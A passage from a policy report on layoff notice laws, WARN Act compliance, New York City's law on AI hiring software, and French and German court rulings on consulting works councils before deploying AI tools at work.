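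Surveys of displaced workers can also miss the people whom notice helps most, because someone who hears of a coming layoff, finds a job and resigns may not report having lost a job. Bowlus and Vilhuber, in *Displaced workers, early leavers, and re-employment wages*, used wage records to follow people who left a failing firm before its layoff, and found that these early leavers went on to earn more than those who stayed to the end. The Swedish records include early leavers because they cover everyone who received notice, however soon they left.

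### State notice laws since 2003

A newer American study, *A Word of WARN-ing* (Malik and Rabier, 2025), comes closer to a natural experiment. It covers seven states that adopted mini-WARN laws from 2003 onwards, including California, New York and New Jersey. Using surveys of 17,086 people who lost their jobs between 1993 and 2019, it compares workers laid off in these states before and after the laws with workers in states that had no such law.

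The laws raised the share of laid-off workers who got at least 30 days' written notice by about four percentage points. To estimate how the notice affected those workers, Malik and Rabier first used the standard method for this kind of data, which essentially divides the laws' effect on joblessness by their effect on notice. This produced the absurd result that long notice cut the chance of a jobless spell by 72 percentage points, although 85% of workers who got long notice had such a spell.

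The cause is probably the small effect on notice. Dividing by 0.04 multiplies any error by 25, so if joblessness fell three points more in the seven states for unrelated reasons, the estimated effect of notice would be a drop of about 75 points.

Malik and Rabier then used a method that gives more weight to workers who probably got notice because of the laws. They estimated that long notice reduced the chance of any jobless spell by 5.3 percentage points, and of a spell longer than a week by 6 points. It had no clear effect on the number of weeks unemployed or on later pay. These results are believable, but they are close to the 4.8 points found by simply comparing similar workers with and without notice, so they may share some of that comparison's bias.

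The benefit was larger for workers with no education beyond high school, for whom long notice reduced the chance of more than a week without work by about 9 percentage points, and for non-union workers, for whom it fell by about 7. Malik and Rabier urge caution about the 9-point figure because so few states changed their laws. It also conflicts with older American research they cite, by Addison and Portugal, which found that written notice mainly helped white-collar workers. The two findings could both be right if employers who gave notice voluntarily gave it to workers who were already well placed, whereas the laws extended it to others.

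New Canadian work may settle some of this. Ontario requires eight weeks' notice for a layoff of 50 to 199 people and 12 weeks for one of 200 to 499. In *Estimating the Cost of Advance Notice for Firms Conducting Mass Layoffs*, a work in progress, Morris finds about 30% more layoffs than expected just below the size at which the longer notice starts. Because employers can adjust the size of a layoff, firms on the two sides of 200 are not alike, and a simple comparison of their workers would mislead. The Swedish comparison at age 55 avoids this problem because employers cannot change a worker's age. The Upjohn Institute's *Strategic Firm Behavior and Worker Outcomes under Advance Notice Regulations* describes a study that will use Canadian administrative records to measure how longer notice affects workers' later employment.

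The studies all find that notice helps some people avoid or shorten a spell without work, but none shows that it prevents long-term unemployment. The Swedish result is the most convincing evidence of cause and effect, while the American laws provide better evidence on how a month or two of notice helps workers without a union.

### How far the results carry over to AI

The workers in all these studies lost their jobs before 2020, mostly when a firm shrank or closed while others in the same line of work were still hiring. In Sweden, those with longer notice also seemed less likely to change occupation or industry, although the estimate is imprecise. If so, part of the benefit came from finding a similar job elsewhere. A call-centre agent with two months' notice would probably apply to other call centres, which may be buying the same software.

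The Swedish figures give a rough idea of how much this matters. Among workers over 55 who found a new job, 64% moved straight into it, and those who did so within six months of getting notice gained 4.5% in pay from the longer notice. Multiplying the two gives 2.9%, nearly all of the average wage gain. If only 30% could move straight into a new job and they still gained 4.5%, the average gain from this source would fall to about 1.4%. It would probably fall further, because people with fewer offers can't be as selective.

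The studies could also overstate the gain to the workforce as a whole, because they compare people who got more notice with people who got less. If someone with more notice takes a good job that another job seeker would have filled, the studies include the first person's gain but may miss the second person's loss. This matters little when there are many openings, but if several call centres dismiss their agents in the same year, earlier notice may mostly change who gets the few jobs left.

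Notice may still keep some of its value. Before correcting for employers' choices, Ruhm found in 1992 that notice significantly reduced joblessness in places with high unemployment, though not on average. Notice may also waste less output. Delaying a departure loses whatever the worker could have produced elsewhere, so an extra month answering calls wastes less if there is little other work. Both the benefits and the losses in the Swedish calculation would shrink, and its small positive total could stay positive or turn negative.

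The Swedish study measures the effect of extending notice from about seven months to nine, while US federal law requires two. Jones and Kuhn's results suggest that the first weeks of notice may have a larger effect than the eighth month, so the Swedish estimate could understate how much two months would help an agent who would otherwise get no notice. But the Swedish workers were in their fifties, when unemployment can be especially hard to escape, and had unions negotiating for them. The non-union, less educated workers in Malik and Rabier's study are probably more like the agents, but the evidence on them is less reliable.

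For people whose occupation is shrinking, the greater danger is long-term unemployment or a permanent drop in pay. The evidence that notice helps with either is weak. Swedish workers both above and below 55 were still earning about a quarter less two years later. Longer notice might help if people used it to retrain, but these studies measured the effect of more time without training.

None of these studies tests notice of a new system. The Swedish workers received letters with their own names and leaving dates. In the survey, some workers began to look for work when their employer reported a coming layoff, but the largest rise came when individuals learned that they were losing their jobs. If the call centre told all 200 agents in January that software might replace 80 of them, they would probably respond more like workers who knew only that a layoff was coming, with less searching and less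 lost output than after individual notice. These studies don't measure how such a warning would affect the 120 agents who stay and work under the scoring software. The Swedish estimates of lost output include colleagues who kept their jobs, but only through the firm's revenue, which doesn't show how those colleagues fared.

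## Compliance and avoidance in filings, audits and lawsuits

Most people who lose their jobs in the United States get no advance notice, partly because the WARN Act exempts most layoffs and partly because employers ignore or avoid the Act. To separate these causes, researchers need to know how many layoffs required notice and how many had it. No agency routinely counts the layoffs that required it, so researchers have had to estimate the number from unemployment claims.

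### Did the WARN Act lead to more notice?

The General Accounting Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, reported in *Plant Closings* that about a third of establishments that closed or made large layoffs before the Act gave no notice.

The Act seemed to change little at first. Using surveys of people who had lost their jobs, Addison and Blackburn (1994) found that the share who had received at least 30 days' written notice did not rise in the Act's first three years, 1989 to 1991.

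Fallick, Jacobs and Krolikowski (2024), in *Advance Layoff Notice Provision and the WARN Act*, used the same surveys through 2022, covering about 45,000 displaced workers. The share who received at least 30 days' written notice was about 9% in 1990 and 1991, jumped to about 20% in the next two years, and stayed near that level. They suspect that employers were slow to learn about the law and to fear it. In a GAO survey from the time, a third of employers were unaware of the Act's provisions or unclear about them. Workers filed few lawsuits until 1991, shortly before the jump.

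Fallick and his co-authors argue that the Act was the likely cause because notice rose in every region at about the same time. But another nationwide change could have produced the same pattern, and the Act took effect everywhere at once, so there is no region without it for comparison. The Act is still the best explanation because the increase was large and lasted 30 years. The 20% is not a compliance rate, because the surveys include people who lost jobs at small firms or in small layoffs that the Act does not cover.

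State laws that covered more layoffs probably raised notice, but only slightly. Malik and Rabier attribute a four-point rise to state laws, with the largest increases where the laws extended to smaller firms. Fallick and colleagues found no visible effect on how many workers got notice in the three large states they examined. Both findings can be right because Malik and Rabier left out many workers whom the laws probably did not cover, such as those in partial layoffs in states that kept the federal one-third rule. The rise among all displaced workers in a state would therefore be smaller than four points, and the surveys include too few people in any one state to detect it.

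When New York raised its required notice from 60 days to 90 in February 2009, the median notice that employers filed rose from close to 60 days to close to 90, and it has stayed there. There was no such rise in Illinois, which did not lengthen its notice period. Employers who file notices therefore respond to the number of days the law requires, but the comparison cannot show whether the change led more employers to file.

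### Covered layoffs without notice

Two GAO audits come closest to measuring compliance. Auditors took a list of large layoffs that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had compiled from unemployment claims, removed those exempt from the WARN Act, and checked the rest against notices on file with the states. The first audit covered only closures in 11 states in 1990, and *Dislocated Workers* (Morra, 1993) presented its results to the Senate. The second, *The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* (GAO, 2003), covered the whole country in 2001.

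| | 1990 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered closures with a notice on file | 46% | 46% |
| Covered mass layoffs with a notice on file | Not measured | 26% |
| Notices dated at least 60 days ahead | 71% | 68% |

Of the 8,350 closures and mass layoffs in 2001, only 1,974 appeared to require notice. The biggest reason was the one-third rule, which excluded layoffs involving about 415,000 workers. In one 1990 case, a manufacturer owed no notice to the 475 workers it dismissed because they made up less than a third of its 1,700 workers.

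Employers filed notices for 717 of the 1,974 covered events, or 36%. GAO calls this an estimate, and it may be too low. The Bureau matched events to notices by employer name and state, so it could have missed notices filed under a parent company's name. Its list also includes only layoffs after which at least 50 people claimed unemployment benefits within five weeks, so it would leave out a layoff if early notice helped enough people find jobs before they left. If matching errors explain half of the 1,257 events without a matched notice, 32% of covered events would still have had no notice.

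Employers also filed 4,632 notices that matched no covered event. GAO concluded that many employers gave notice when they did not have to, as the Act encourages. The filing rate for closures was the same in 1990 and 2001, although the worker surveys show notice doubling in between. Some of that increase could have come from employers that owed no notice but sent one to be safe. The two audits also covered different states, so the real filing rate may have changed without the figures showing it.

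Many layoff notices are still late. Revelio Labs' *WARNing* (2025), an analysis by a company that sells workforce data, found that employers filed just over 60% of notices at least 60 days ahead in 2024. The figure was 13% in 2020, when the pandemic suddenly closed businesses. The median notice in 2024 ranged from 28 days in Mississippi to 92 in New Jersey. In Alabama, most employers that have filed notices since 1998 gave less than 60 days, according to Bloomberg Government's *Layoff Surge Spurs Fresh Push to Update Federal, State WARN Acts* (2025). These figures overstate compliance because they leave out employers that filed nothing.

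Late notice particularly affects the state offices that help displaced workers. In 1990, 54% of notices reached those offices less than 60 days before the layoff or closure, and 20 of the 397 that GAO sampled arrived afterward.

### Why few workers sue

Because no federal agency enforces the WARN Act, compliance depends on the risk of a lawsuit, and for years that risk was small. GAO knew of only 66 suits by December 1992, although about 7,000 closures and mass layoffs took place in 1990 and 1991 alone. Bloomberg Government counted more than 200 federal suits citing the Act in the 12 months to December 2025, but some mentioned it only briefly in disputes about other matters, such as discrimination.

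Morra gave three reasons for the small number of lawsuits: lawyers cost money, a win brings at most 60 days' pay and benefits, and court rulings were uncertain. Local governments can sue too, but officials feared a reputation for being hostile to business. Lawyers also turned cases down because they could not tell whether the Act applied. A dismissed agent knows that no notice came but may not know how many colleagues left that month or how many people the site employed.

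Workers can overcome the cost of a lawsuit by suing together. Few lawyers would take on a single agent's claim of about $8,600, but if the call centre dismissed all 80 agents without notice, their joint claim would be worth about $688,000. However, an employer can make its staff agree in advance to take disputes to private arbitration individually, which splits the joint claim into 80 small ones.

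In 1993 GAO suggested that Congress consider giving the Department of Labor the power to enforce the Act. GAO's web page for the report, *Dislocated Workers*, now lists the suggestion as closed because Congress never acted on it. The Fair Warning Act, still pending in Congress, would instead add 30 days' pay to the damages, ban advance agreements to arbitrate or to give up group lawsuits, and have the Department publish a searchable database of notices, according to the law firm Proskauer. A worker who found no notice there would have some evidence to take to a lawyer.

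### Ways round the duty

Giving notice harms employers less than opponents of the Act predicted. In GAO's first survey, 61% of employers that gave notice said it cost them under $500. About 29% saw productivity fall, a cost that is harder to put in dollars. In the second audit, 17 of 23 employers said some staff resigned early, but only two called this a hardship. Two reported sabotage. Employers that still want to avoid giving notice have several ways to do so, though the evidence is much better for some than for others.

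**Splitting a layoff.** Suppose a site with 200 full-time staff lays off 40 people on 15 January and another 40 on 15 May, a total of 40% of its staff. Federal law requires no notice for either cut, because each affects fewer than 50 people and they are 120 days apart. The Act adds smaller cuts together only if they fall within 90 days of each other.

If the second cut is on 15 March, the two cuts are 59 days apart and total 80 people, which is more than 50 and more than a third of the site. The employer owes all 80 people 60 days' notice unless it can show that the cuts had separate causes. It might be able to show this if a client left in January and software took over calls in March, but probably not if software caused both cuts. The 40 people who left in January should have received notice by mid-November. If they did not, the March cut also puts the employer in breach for January, and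 it could owe those 40 people up to $344,000 at $200 a working day. It could avoid this by delaying the second cut until after 15 April, which would cost about a month's extra wages for 40 people, who would be working in the meantime.

| | Second cut in March | Second cut in May |
|---|---|---|
| Federal WARN Act | Notice to all 80, unless the causes were separate | No notice |
| California | No notice | No notice |
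| EU directive | Consultation before each cut | Consultation before each cut |
| Fair Warning Act, if passed | 90 days' notice before each cut | 90 days' notice before each cut |

The timing of 40 dismissals makes no difference under the EU directive or the Fair Warning Act because 40 is enough to meet either threshold. The Fair Warning Act is a bill that would require notice for 10 dismissals at a site within 90 days.

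The law firm Parker Poe (2025) reports that some employers delay layoffs for this reason. Lawyers told GAO in 2003 that some employers dismissed people in waves or manipulated their numbers to stay under the one-third rule, while others found the thresholds too confusing to apply. Neither source reports how common these practices are.

The growing share of small layoffs in WARN notices is weak evidence that employers are avoiding the Act. Axios' *It's a rolling layoff world* (2025) reports an analysis by the employer-review site Glassdoor, which found that layoffs of fewer than 50 people rose from 38% of those in WARN notices in 2015 to 51%. An employer that keeps a layoff under 50 to escape the Act files no notice, so it would not be in the data. The increase could instead mean that more states require notice of small layoffs.

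Morris found a cluster of layoffs just below Ontario's threshold for longer notice, which is stronger evidence that employers adjust layoffs to the rules. To run the same test at the American threshold of 50, researchers would need payroll or benefit records, which include layoffs that employers did not have to report.

Representatives of both employers and workers told GAO that some companies pay workers instead of giving them notice. The Department of Labor says that neither the Act nor its regulations recognise this practice. But the Act subtracts wages paid for the days of missed notice from what the employer owes, so an employer that pays in full would owe nothing more in court. GAO objected, as did Ehrenberg and Jakubson, that the practice deprives state agencies of time to prepare help.

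An employer can ask workers to waive their right to notice, sometimes in return for severance, and courts have upheld such agreements. GAO thought waivers and pay might partly explain the missing notices, but it had no count of either. The Fair Warning Act would let workers give up their claims only in a settlement negotiated by their own lawyer or a union.

**Remote staff.** The federal Act counts dismissals at a "single site" but does not say which site a home worker belongs to. If all 200 agents worked from home and a court treated each home as a separate site, the company could dismiss everyone without reaching 50 dismissals at any site. Courts decide such cases on their facts, so an employer cannot rely on that outcome. The Sugar Law Center, a legal non-profit in Detroit, told Bloomberg Government that it often hears from laid-off remote workers who received no notice. These complaints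 show that the problem exists but not how common it is, because people who call a legal centre are not a representative sample. In August 2026 the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reported that the Department of Labor was considering a rule to settle the question.

A company that hires another firm to answer its calls does not normally employ the agents. If a bank replaces its contractor with a chatbot, the contractor has to give the agents notice, but it may learn of the decision too late to do so. The proposed Fair Warning Act would make the bank share this duty if it had enough control over the contractor's site. GAO found that courts already use different tests for the simpler question of when a parent company is responsible for its subsidiary's layoffs. The evidence that companies use contractors to avoid the WARN Act is the weakest of all, because it consists of legal disputes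 and proposals for reform.

**Claimed exceptions.** An employer can give shorter notice by claiming an exception in the notice, for instance that it could not have foreseen the circumstances. That was the most common exception in the 2001 notices that GAO read. Revelio Labs found that notice periods in 2023 and 2024 clustered at 60 days and zero, and attributes the zeros mainly to exceptions. Some of those employers may instead have paid their workers to leave at once, or broken the law. Nobody checks a claimed exception unless a worker sues, and then the employer has to prove that it applies.

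### New York City's law on hiring software

Workers know when they have been laid off, but job applicants usually cannot tell whether software ranked their applications. One law on such software shows how much harder compliance is to measure when only the employer knows whether the law applies.

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) took effect in July 2023. It covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to help decide whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such a tool must do three things:

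- have an independent auditor test it every year for differences by sex, race and ethnicity
- publish a summary of the results on its website
- tell candidates beforehand that it will use the tool, and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses

Candidates can ask for another form of assessment, but the employer has to provide one only if another law requires it. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Employers do not have to stop using a tool that fails the test.

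*Null Compliance* (2024) was the first large count of the audit reports and candidate notices that employers had posted. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University posed as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers that were hiring in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. The sample also overrepresented companies that hire Cornell graduates.

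These counts cannot be turned into a compliance rate, because an employer without an audit might be breaking the law or might not use such software at all. The researchers call this "null compliance". When Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, wrote to the employers on the researchers' behalf, 26 replied, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them. One said that, to comply, it had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York City.

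In a later search, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, had found more audits, 116 by November 2024, after hundreds of hours of work. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. According to an industry report, over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, although much of it may fall outside the law. The city keeps no register of audits, and some companies erased the record of earlier years by posting the new audit in place of the old one at the same web address.

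### How employers could decide that the law did not apply

Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule another conclusion, such as a manager's. Two companies that use the same software differently can therefore have different duties.

Suppose the call centre were in New York City and used its call scores to help choose team leaders. If the score counted for 40% of the decision, and an interview and a manager's rating for 30% each, the law would apply. If the company cut the score to 32% and raised the other two to 34% each, the law would no longer apply, as long as the score could not overrule the managers. The software would rate agents the same way, and any bias in it would still affect who got promoted. Agents could not find out what the weights were or that they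 had changed.

The risk of discrimination lawsuits may give some companies a stronger reason than cost to stay outside the law. American regulators often treat it as a sign of possible discrimination when one group's success rate is less than four-fifths of another's. If 50% of men and 35% of women pass a screening tool, the ratio is 0.7, and a published audit would make that figure available to anyone considering a lawsuit. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits the students found were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. One employer removed a report with ratios under 0.8 before the students began their search. The researchers could not establish why, and the employer may have stopped using the tool. The largest possible fine for one continuing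 violation is about $547,500 a year, which could be less than the cost of a discrimination case.

### The Comptroller's audit and what the city did next

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and relies mainly on complaints to do so. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings.

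The Comptroller's staff placed test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. They also repeated the department's review of what 32 companies had published and found at least 17 potential problems, where the department had found one. The department had not used its enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. All 32 companies had published something, so the review did not cover companies that had decided the law did not apply to them.

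The department accepted most of the recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. Demonstrations could matter most, because inspectors could see how a recruiter uses a score and judge whether the law applies. But *Null Compliance* points out that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, so it may have to rely on employers' cooperation. DLA Piper expects more investigations and higher fines. The city has also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees but does not change who has to publish an audit.

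### What makes a duty hold

Employers complied most closely with New York State's 90-day rule. It requires one number, the notice shows the date of the layoff, and the state's labour commissioner can order an employer to pay. The federal Act requires an equally simple notice, but employers must first apply rules on site size, part-time staff and 90-day windows that lawyers find difficult. Employers complied least with Local Law 144, because they decide whether it applies to them and the people who could complain do not know they have a reason to.

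Notice rose soon after workers began to sue under WARN, which suggests that enforcement matters too. But that is a single sequence of events, and employers were learning about the law in the same years. New York City did have an agency in charge, but it depended on complaints about something that applicants cannot see. Inspections suit that kind of duty better than complaints, provided inspectors can ask to see the software and the records of how managers used it.

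Two of California's newer rules share this weakness. The privacy rules let the employer judge whether a person was meaningfully involved in a decision, and SB 951 lets the employer judge whether AI was a substantial cause of a layoff. Both could lead to a similar kind of null compliance, in which a missing notice might mean that the employer uses no such software, considers itself exempt or is breaking the law.

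German co-determination avoids this problem because it depends on what a device can do. The call centre could not escape it by cutting the score from 40% to 32%, and a works council left out of the planning can go to court. But such a broad rule also covers much harmless software, which was Governor Newsom's objection to California's general notice bill.

A narrower law could instead require employers to record their decision not to comply. For example, New York City could require every employer that scores candidates with software to register the tool and state why it believes the law does not apply. Registering would cost far less than an audit, and inspectors would have a list of claims to check.

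## Court rulings and company case studies on consultation over AI

In New York City, employers decide for themselves whether the law on hiring software applies to them, and outsiders can rarely tell if they are wrong. French employers have less freedom to do this, because works council members are employees and can see new software on their colleagues' screens. Since early 2025, several French councils have taken their employers to court over AI. Most of the rulings are emergency orders, in which the judge asks only whether the employer has plainly broken the law, so a full trial could end differently.

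### A pilot that was already a launch

In January 2024 a company showed its works council a plan for several AI applications, including Finovox, which detects forged documents, and Synthesia, which makes videos with artificial presenters. The council asked to be heard before the tools came into use. The company eventually opened a consultation, but staff used the tools in the meantime. The company maintained that it did not have to consult the council because it was only testing them.

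The council went to court in Nanterre, near Paris. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the judge looked at how many people already had the tools. Everyone who reported to the chief operating officer could use Finovox, and the company had trained its entire communications department on Synthesia. On 14 February 2025 the court held that this was a first use of the tools, not an experiment. It suspended the project until the consultation ended and awarded the council €5,000 in damages. The council had asked for a penalty of €50,000 a day, but the court set it at €1,000 a day for each breach, for up to 90 days.

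The ruling did not fully settle whether an employer must consult on the test itself or only at the end, when it uses the results to choose a system. Semaine sociale Lamy (2025), a French labour-law journal, identified this as the underlying question. Ogletree Deakins thinks a small experiment is still possible if the company consults before full deployment, but warns that a court may see a broad experiment as proof that managers have already decided.

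### Writing tools at a magazine publisher

Infopro Digital publishes French trade magazines such as *L'Usine nouvelle*. According to *L'IA suspendue*, a commentary by CMS, a law firm that advises employers, the company gave staff AI tools to improve the style of articles, transcribe recordings, summarise texts and draft articles from the transcripts. The works councils of two subsidiaries asked to negotiate how the company would use AI, and management refused. The councils say, in SNJ's *Le tribunal dit stop au déploiement de l'Intelligence artificielle générative*, that managers told them generative AI was not new and would not affect jobs or the organisation of work.

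On 15 July 2025 the court in Créteil found it beyond serious dispute that AI is a new technology and that using it in the press is likely to affect working conditions. It ordered the company to pay each council €5,000 in damages and to switch off the tools until the consultation ended, with a penalty of €1,000 a day. The company's internal working groups on AI could continue. The judge also noted that an employer making a complex decision in stages must consult at each one.

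The councils described what the company did next in SNJ-CGT's *Déploiement des outils d'intelligence artificielle générative (IAg) à Infopro Digital* (2025). At the end of August, management switched off only two tools, ChatGPT and an in-house one called Digi. The consultations began in late September. After two months of work, an expert firm found the company's plan largely incomplete and its staff untrained and poorly informed. Both councils gave unfavourable opinions. Management rejected their requests for an AI charter and for regular consultations during the rollout, promised only a training plan, and then switched the two tools back on.

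This account comes from the councils, which had reason to make the company look stubborn. If it is accurate, a court victory and an expert review led to a pause of about three months and some training, but no changes to the tools. The councils reported no new protection for jobs.

### One tool suspended and one allowed

The central works council at the state broadcaster France Télévisions challenged two tools in one case. MedIAGen is a secure platform that lets staff use generative AI products and build assistants for particular tasks. About 800 people had used it since spring 2024, and management wanted to offer it to everyone. Raiponse is a chatbot that has answered staff questions about human resources since 2022. Its second version, launched in March 2025, runs on a large language model and covers more topics.

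The company argued that neither tool was new technology or affected working conditions. It said employees were already visiting AI websites from their work computers, so MedIAGen only made this safer, and nobody had to use it. Until 2018, French law required consultation only on important projects to introduce technology, and only if they could affect matters such as jobs, pay or training. The current text has no such conditions, so the judge held in the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 02 septembre 2025* (2025) that a likely effect on workers' situation was enough to require consultation.

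MedIAGen met that test largely because of the company's own presentations, which promised operational efficiency and described assistants that could automate everyday tasks. Staff also had to take a course before they could log in, which the judge expected to increase use. The company could not present the wider rollout as a mere extension because it had not consulted the council when it first offered the platform in 2024. The court ordered the company to open a consultation within 15 days and to suspend the rollout, with a penalty of €1,500 a day on each order for up to six months.

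Raiponse stayed in service because the council had already given an opinion on the first version, and the judge found that the second added topics and documents but no new functions that would affect workers. The council feared that wrong answers might lead people to give up their rights, but the old version already got about 15% of answers wrong. The court refused damages for either tool, because the company had at least told the council about MedIAGen and had an arguable case that it did not have to do more.

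Management does seem to have consulted the central council on AI afterwards. According to the union SUD France Télévisions (2026), managers would not give a staff commission the full results of AI tests in drama production in May 2026 because they were saving them for a central council consultation at the end of that month. The union's account does not show whether the company changed MedIAGen. A regional council got little from consultation on another project, a "production assistant" for television control rooms, which may not involve AI. The council made recommendations in January 2026. In May, its members complained in *Résolution des élus CSE réseau France 3* (CSE du Réseau France 3, 2026) that management's replies were mostly statements of principle without precise commitments.

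### Software that would feed into appraisals

CS Group France, an IT company with about 2,000 employees in the country, used a program called Whoz in only two business units to record employees' skills and generate their CVs. When the licence was about to expire, managers chose two replacements, Napta and Cornerstone Skills, for the whole company. They informed the central works council on 17 September 2025 but refused to consult it, arguing that Whoz already used AI, the new programs did the same things, and employees could choose whether to use them.

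The Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre accepted much of this in its *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (2026), finding that Whoz already used AI and that the new programs' functions did not go substantially further. But according to the minutes of the September meeting, managers had said that adoption would be "inevitable". They planned to use the data in annual appraisals, project assignments and training decisions. Whoz had not been used in appraisals. The court therefore ordered a consultation and a suspension, each with a penalty of €500 a day for up to 90 days.

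In *Déploiement de l'IA*, CMS concludes that a tool's effects now matter more than its technical novelty, and argues that some of the reasoning in these cases stretches the law. The judge relied on two changes that call-centre agents would recognise: the software would reach everyone, and managers would use its output to evaluate people.

### A Copilot trial that needed no consultation

Twelve days later, on 10 February 2026, the court in Paris sided with an employer that had offered staff a four-month trial of Microsoft's Copilot 365, an assistant that can help with tasks such as drafting and summarising. Only volunteers took part, and they received training. The works council had appointed an expert, claiming that the trial was an important project that changed working conditions or health and safety.

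CMS's *Copilot 365 n'est pas un projet important* explains that the court rejected this claim for two reasons, each sufficient on its own. The company was running a limited experiment and had not yet decided to deploy the tool. The council also had no evidence of effects beyond the possibility that jobs would disappear or work would intensify. The assistant was not tied to particular tasks or posts, and the judge added that higher productivity is not in itself a health risk.

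The council might have done better by arguing that Copilot was a new technology, since the judge in the France Télévisions case had held that consultation on this ground does not require an important project. CMS doubts this argument would have helped, because the council would still have needed to identify a foreseeable effect on workers.

### The appeal ruling

On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal ruled on a specialist media company that had let staff use ChatGPT under an IT policy and put its own editorial assistant on the intranet. The assistant transcribed recordings, corrected and rephrased text, and suggested headlines. Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026), a law firm's summary, does not name the company, whose tools closely resemble Infopro's.

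The court held that a technology is new if it is new to the company, even if it is common elsewhere. The company still had to consult even though employees had already tried AI tools on their own initiative. The assistant was available to staff on the intranet and was likely to change their working conditions and the nature and amount of their work. The court suspended the tools until the company had finished consulting. This ruling carries more weight than lower-court rulings and makes it much harder for employers to argue that they need not consult because everyone already uses ChatGPT.

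### Where French judges draw the line

| Ruling | Tool | Who had it or would get it | Consultation required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanterre, February 2025 | Finovox and Synthesia | Whole departments, for months | Yes |
| Créteil, July 2025 | Writing and transcription tools | Staff at two publishers | Yes |
| Paris, September 2025 | MedIAGen | 800 people, then all staff | Yes |
| Paris, September 2025 | Raiponse, version 2 | All staff, who already had version 1 | No |
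| Nanterre, January 2026 | Napta and Cornerstone Skills | All staff, with use in appraisals | Yes |
| Paris, February 2026 | Copilot 365 | Volunteers, for four months | No |
| Court of Appeal, May 2026 | ChatGPT and an editorial assistant | Staff of a media company | Yes |

A trial counts as a test if it is short, has a fixed end and comes before the decision to deploy. It helps if the participants are volunteers. Once a whole department has the tool and has trained on it, judges are likely to treat the trial as a deployment. CMS accepts that a council can demand consultation if a trial lasts so long that the outcome becomes inevitable.

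An employer can upgrade an existing tool without a new consultation if the upgrade does not change how the tool affects people's work. The employer probably must consult again if it extends the tool to everyone or starts using the data in appraisals. Making the tool optional helps an employer's case, but it was not enough in the MedIAGen case.

The call centre would have a weak case for calling its pilot a test, because it lasts from April to September, managers have already chosen the vendor and set the date for the full rollout, and the scores will feed into reviews and bonuses. A two-month trial with twenty volunteers, and no scores going to their supervisors, would be more like the Copilot trial. Even then, the separate French rule on monitoring staff might require consultation.

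Employers lost two of these cases partly because of their own statements. France Télévisions had promised efficiency in its presentations, and CS Group's managers had spoken frankly in a meeting with the council. Other companies may respond by telling their councils less, which would make consultation less useful.

### Germany's ChatGPT case

German works councils can block technology that monitors employees, so their cases depend on whether a tool monitors them. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court considered an employer that wanted staff to use ChatGPT for work. According to Freshfields, the company had not installed it on its own systems, and employees had to set up private accounts and use it in a web browser.

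The works council asked for an urgent order to stop this, and the court refused. It held that rules on using ChatGPT concern how people do their work, which the employer can decide alone, rather than their conduct in the workplace, where the council has a say. The employer also could not monitor anyone through ChatGPT, because it had no access to the accounts. Browsers can record which pages people visit, but an agreement with the works council already covered browsers.

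A French court would probably have ordered a consultation on the same facts, because it would have asked whether the tool affected people's work. The German veto is stronger, but it depends on whether the employer can use the tool to monitor workers. If the company later bought ChatGPT licences that let it see who used the tool and how often, it would probably need the council's agreement. The council would still have no veto over the private accounts, although they may put company data at greater risk.

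A German works council can also have a say over AI that doesn't monitor workers. For example, a tool that helps choose whom to make redundant may fall under the council's right to approve selection guidelines, according to Covington's *Works council rights in AI implementation projects* (2026). If the call centre used its scores to pick the 80 agents, its council could contest how it chose them.

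Some employers try to keep AI away from their works councils. *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management*, based on interviews and group discussions about German companies, reports that firms sometimes play down the AI in their HR tools to avoid scrutiny. One interviewee said companies increasingly move sensitive analytics out of reach of local works councils and strict German and EU rules. An interview study cannot show how common this is, but the tactic makes sense when a council's veto depends on where and how an employer processes data.

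Projects run from abroad cause similar trouble unintentionally. *Negotiating artificial intelligence at the company level*, from the Berlin research institute HIIG, notes that German works councils often face managers in other countries who do not know the German rules, and that the councils get too little information about the projects. A European works council could question the head office directly. industriAll Europe's *Artificial intelligence at the workplace* (2024) urges these councils to raise AI early, because current investment decisions will shape future working conditions. This is a union federation's advice on what councils could ask for, and it does not show what any of them has obtained.

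### What German councils have negotiated

German councils usually use their veto to negotiate terms. Deutsche Telekom and its group works council began with a general agreement, the *KI Manifest* (2022), on how the company would introduce and use AI. The company later made a separate agreement on Eightfold, an AI system that matches people to vacancies and projects. Bargmann (2025), in *KI-unterstützte Prozesse im Personalmanagement*, explains that hiring had been so slow that outside applicants were taking other jobs.

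Employers have reasons to like this order. The CHRO Association's *A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026), written for HR managers, recommends agreements on categories of AI use, because a company will replace individual tools long before it wants to renegotiate. It also recommends involving the council early and preparing a technical briefing before talks start. A general agreement could work against a council if it approved a category before anyone knew what the tools in it would do, so the second agreement, on a particular system, matters.

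The study closest to the hypothetical call centre compared call centres at two similar telecommunications companies, one in Germany and one in Norway. Greco (2023) reports that Virginia Doellgast, a professor of employment relations at Cornell University, and her co-authors found that worker representatives in both countries had protected workers' privacy. Doellgast considers legal rights crucial but says countries can provide them in different ways.

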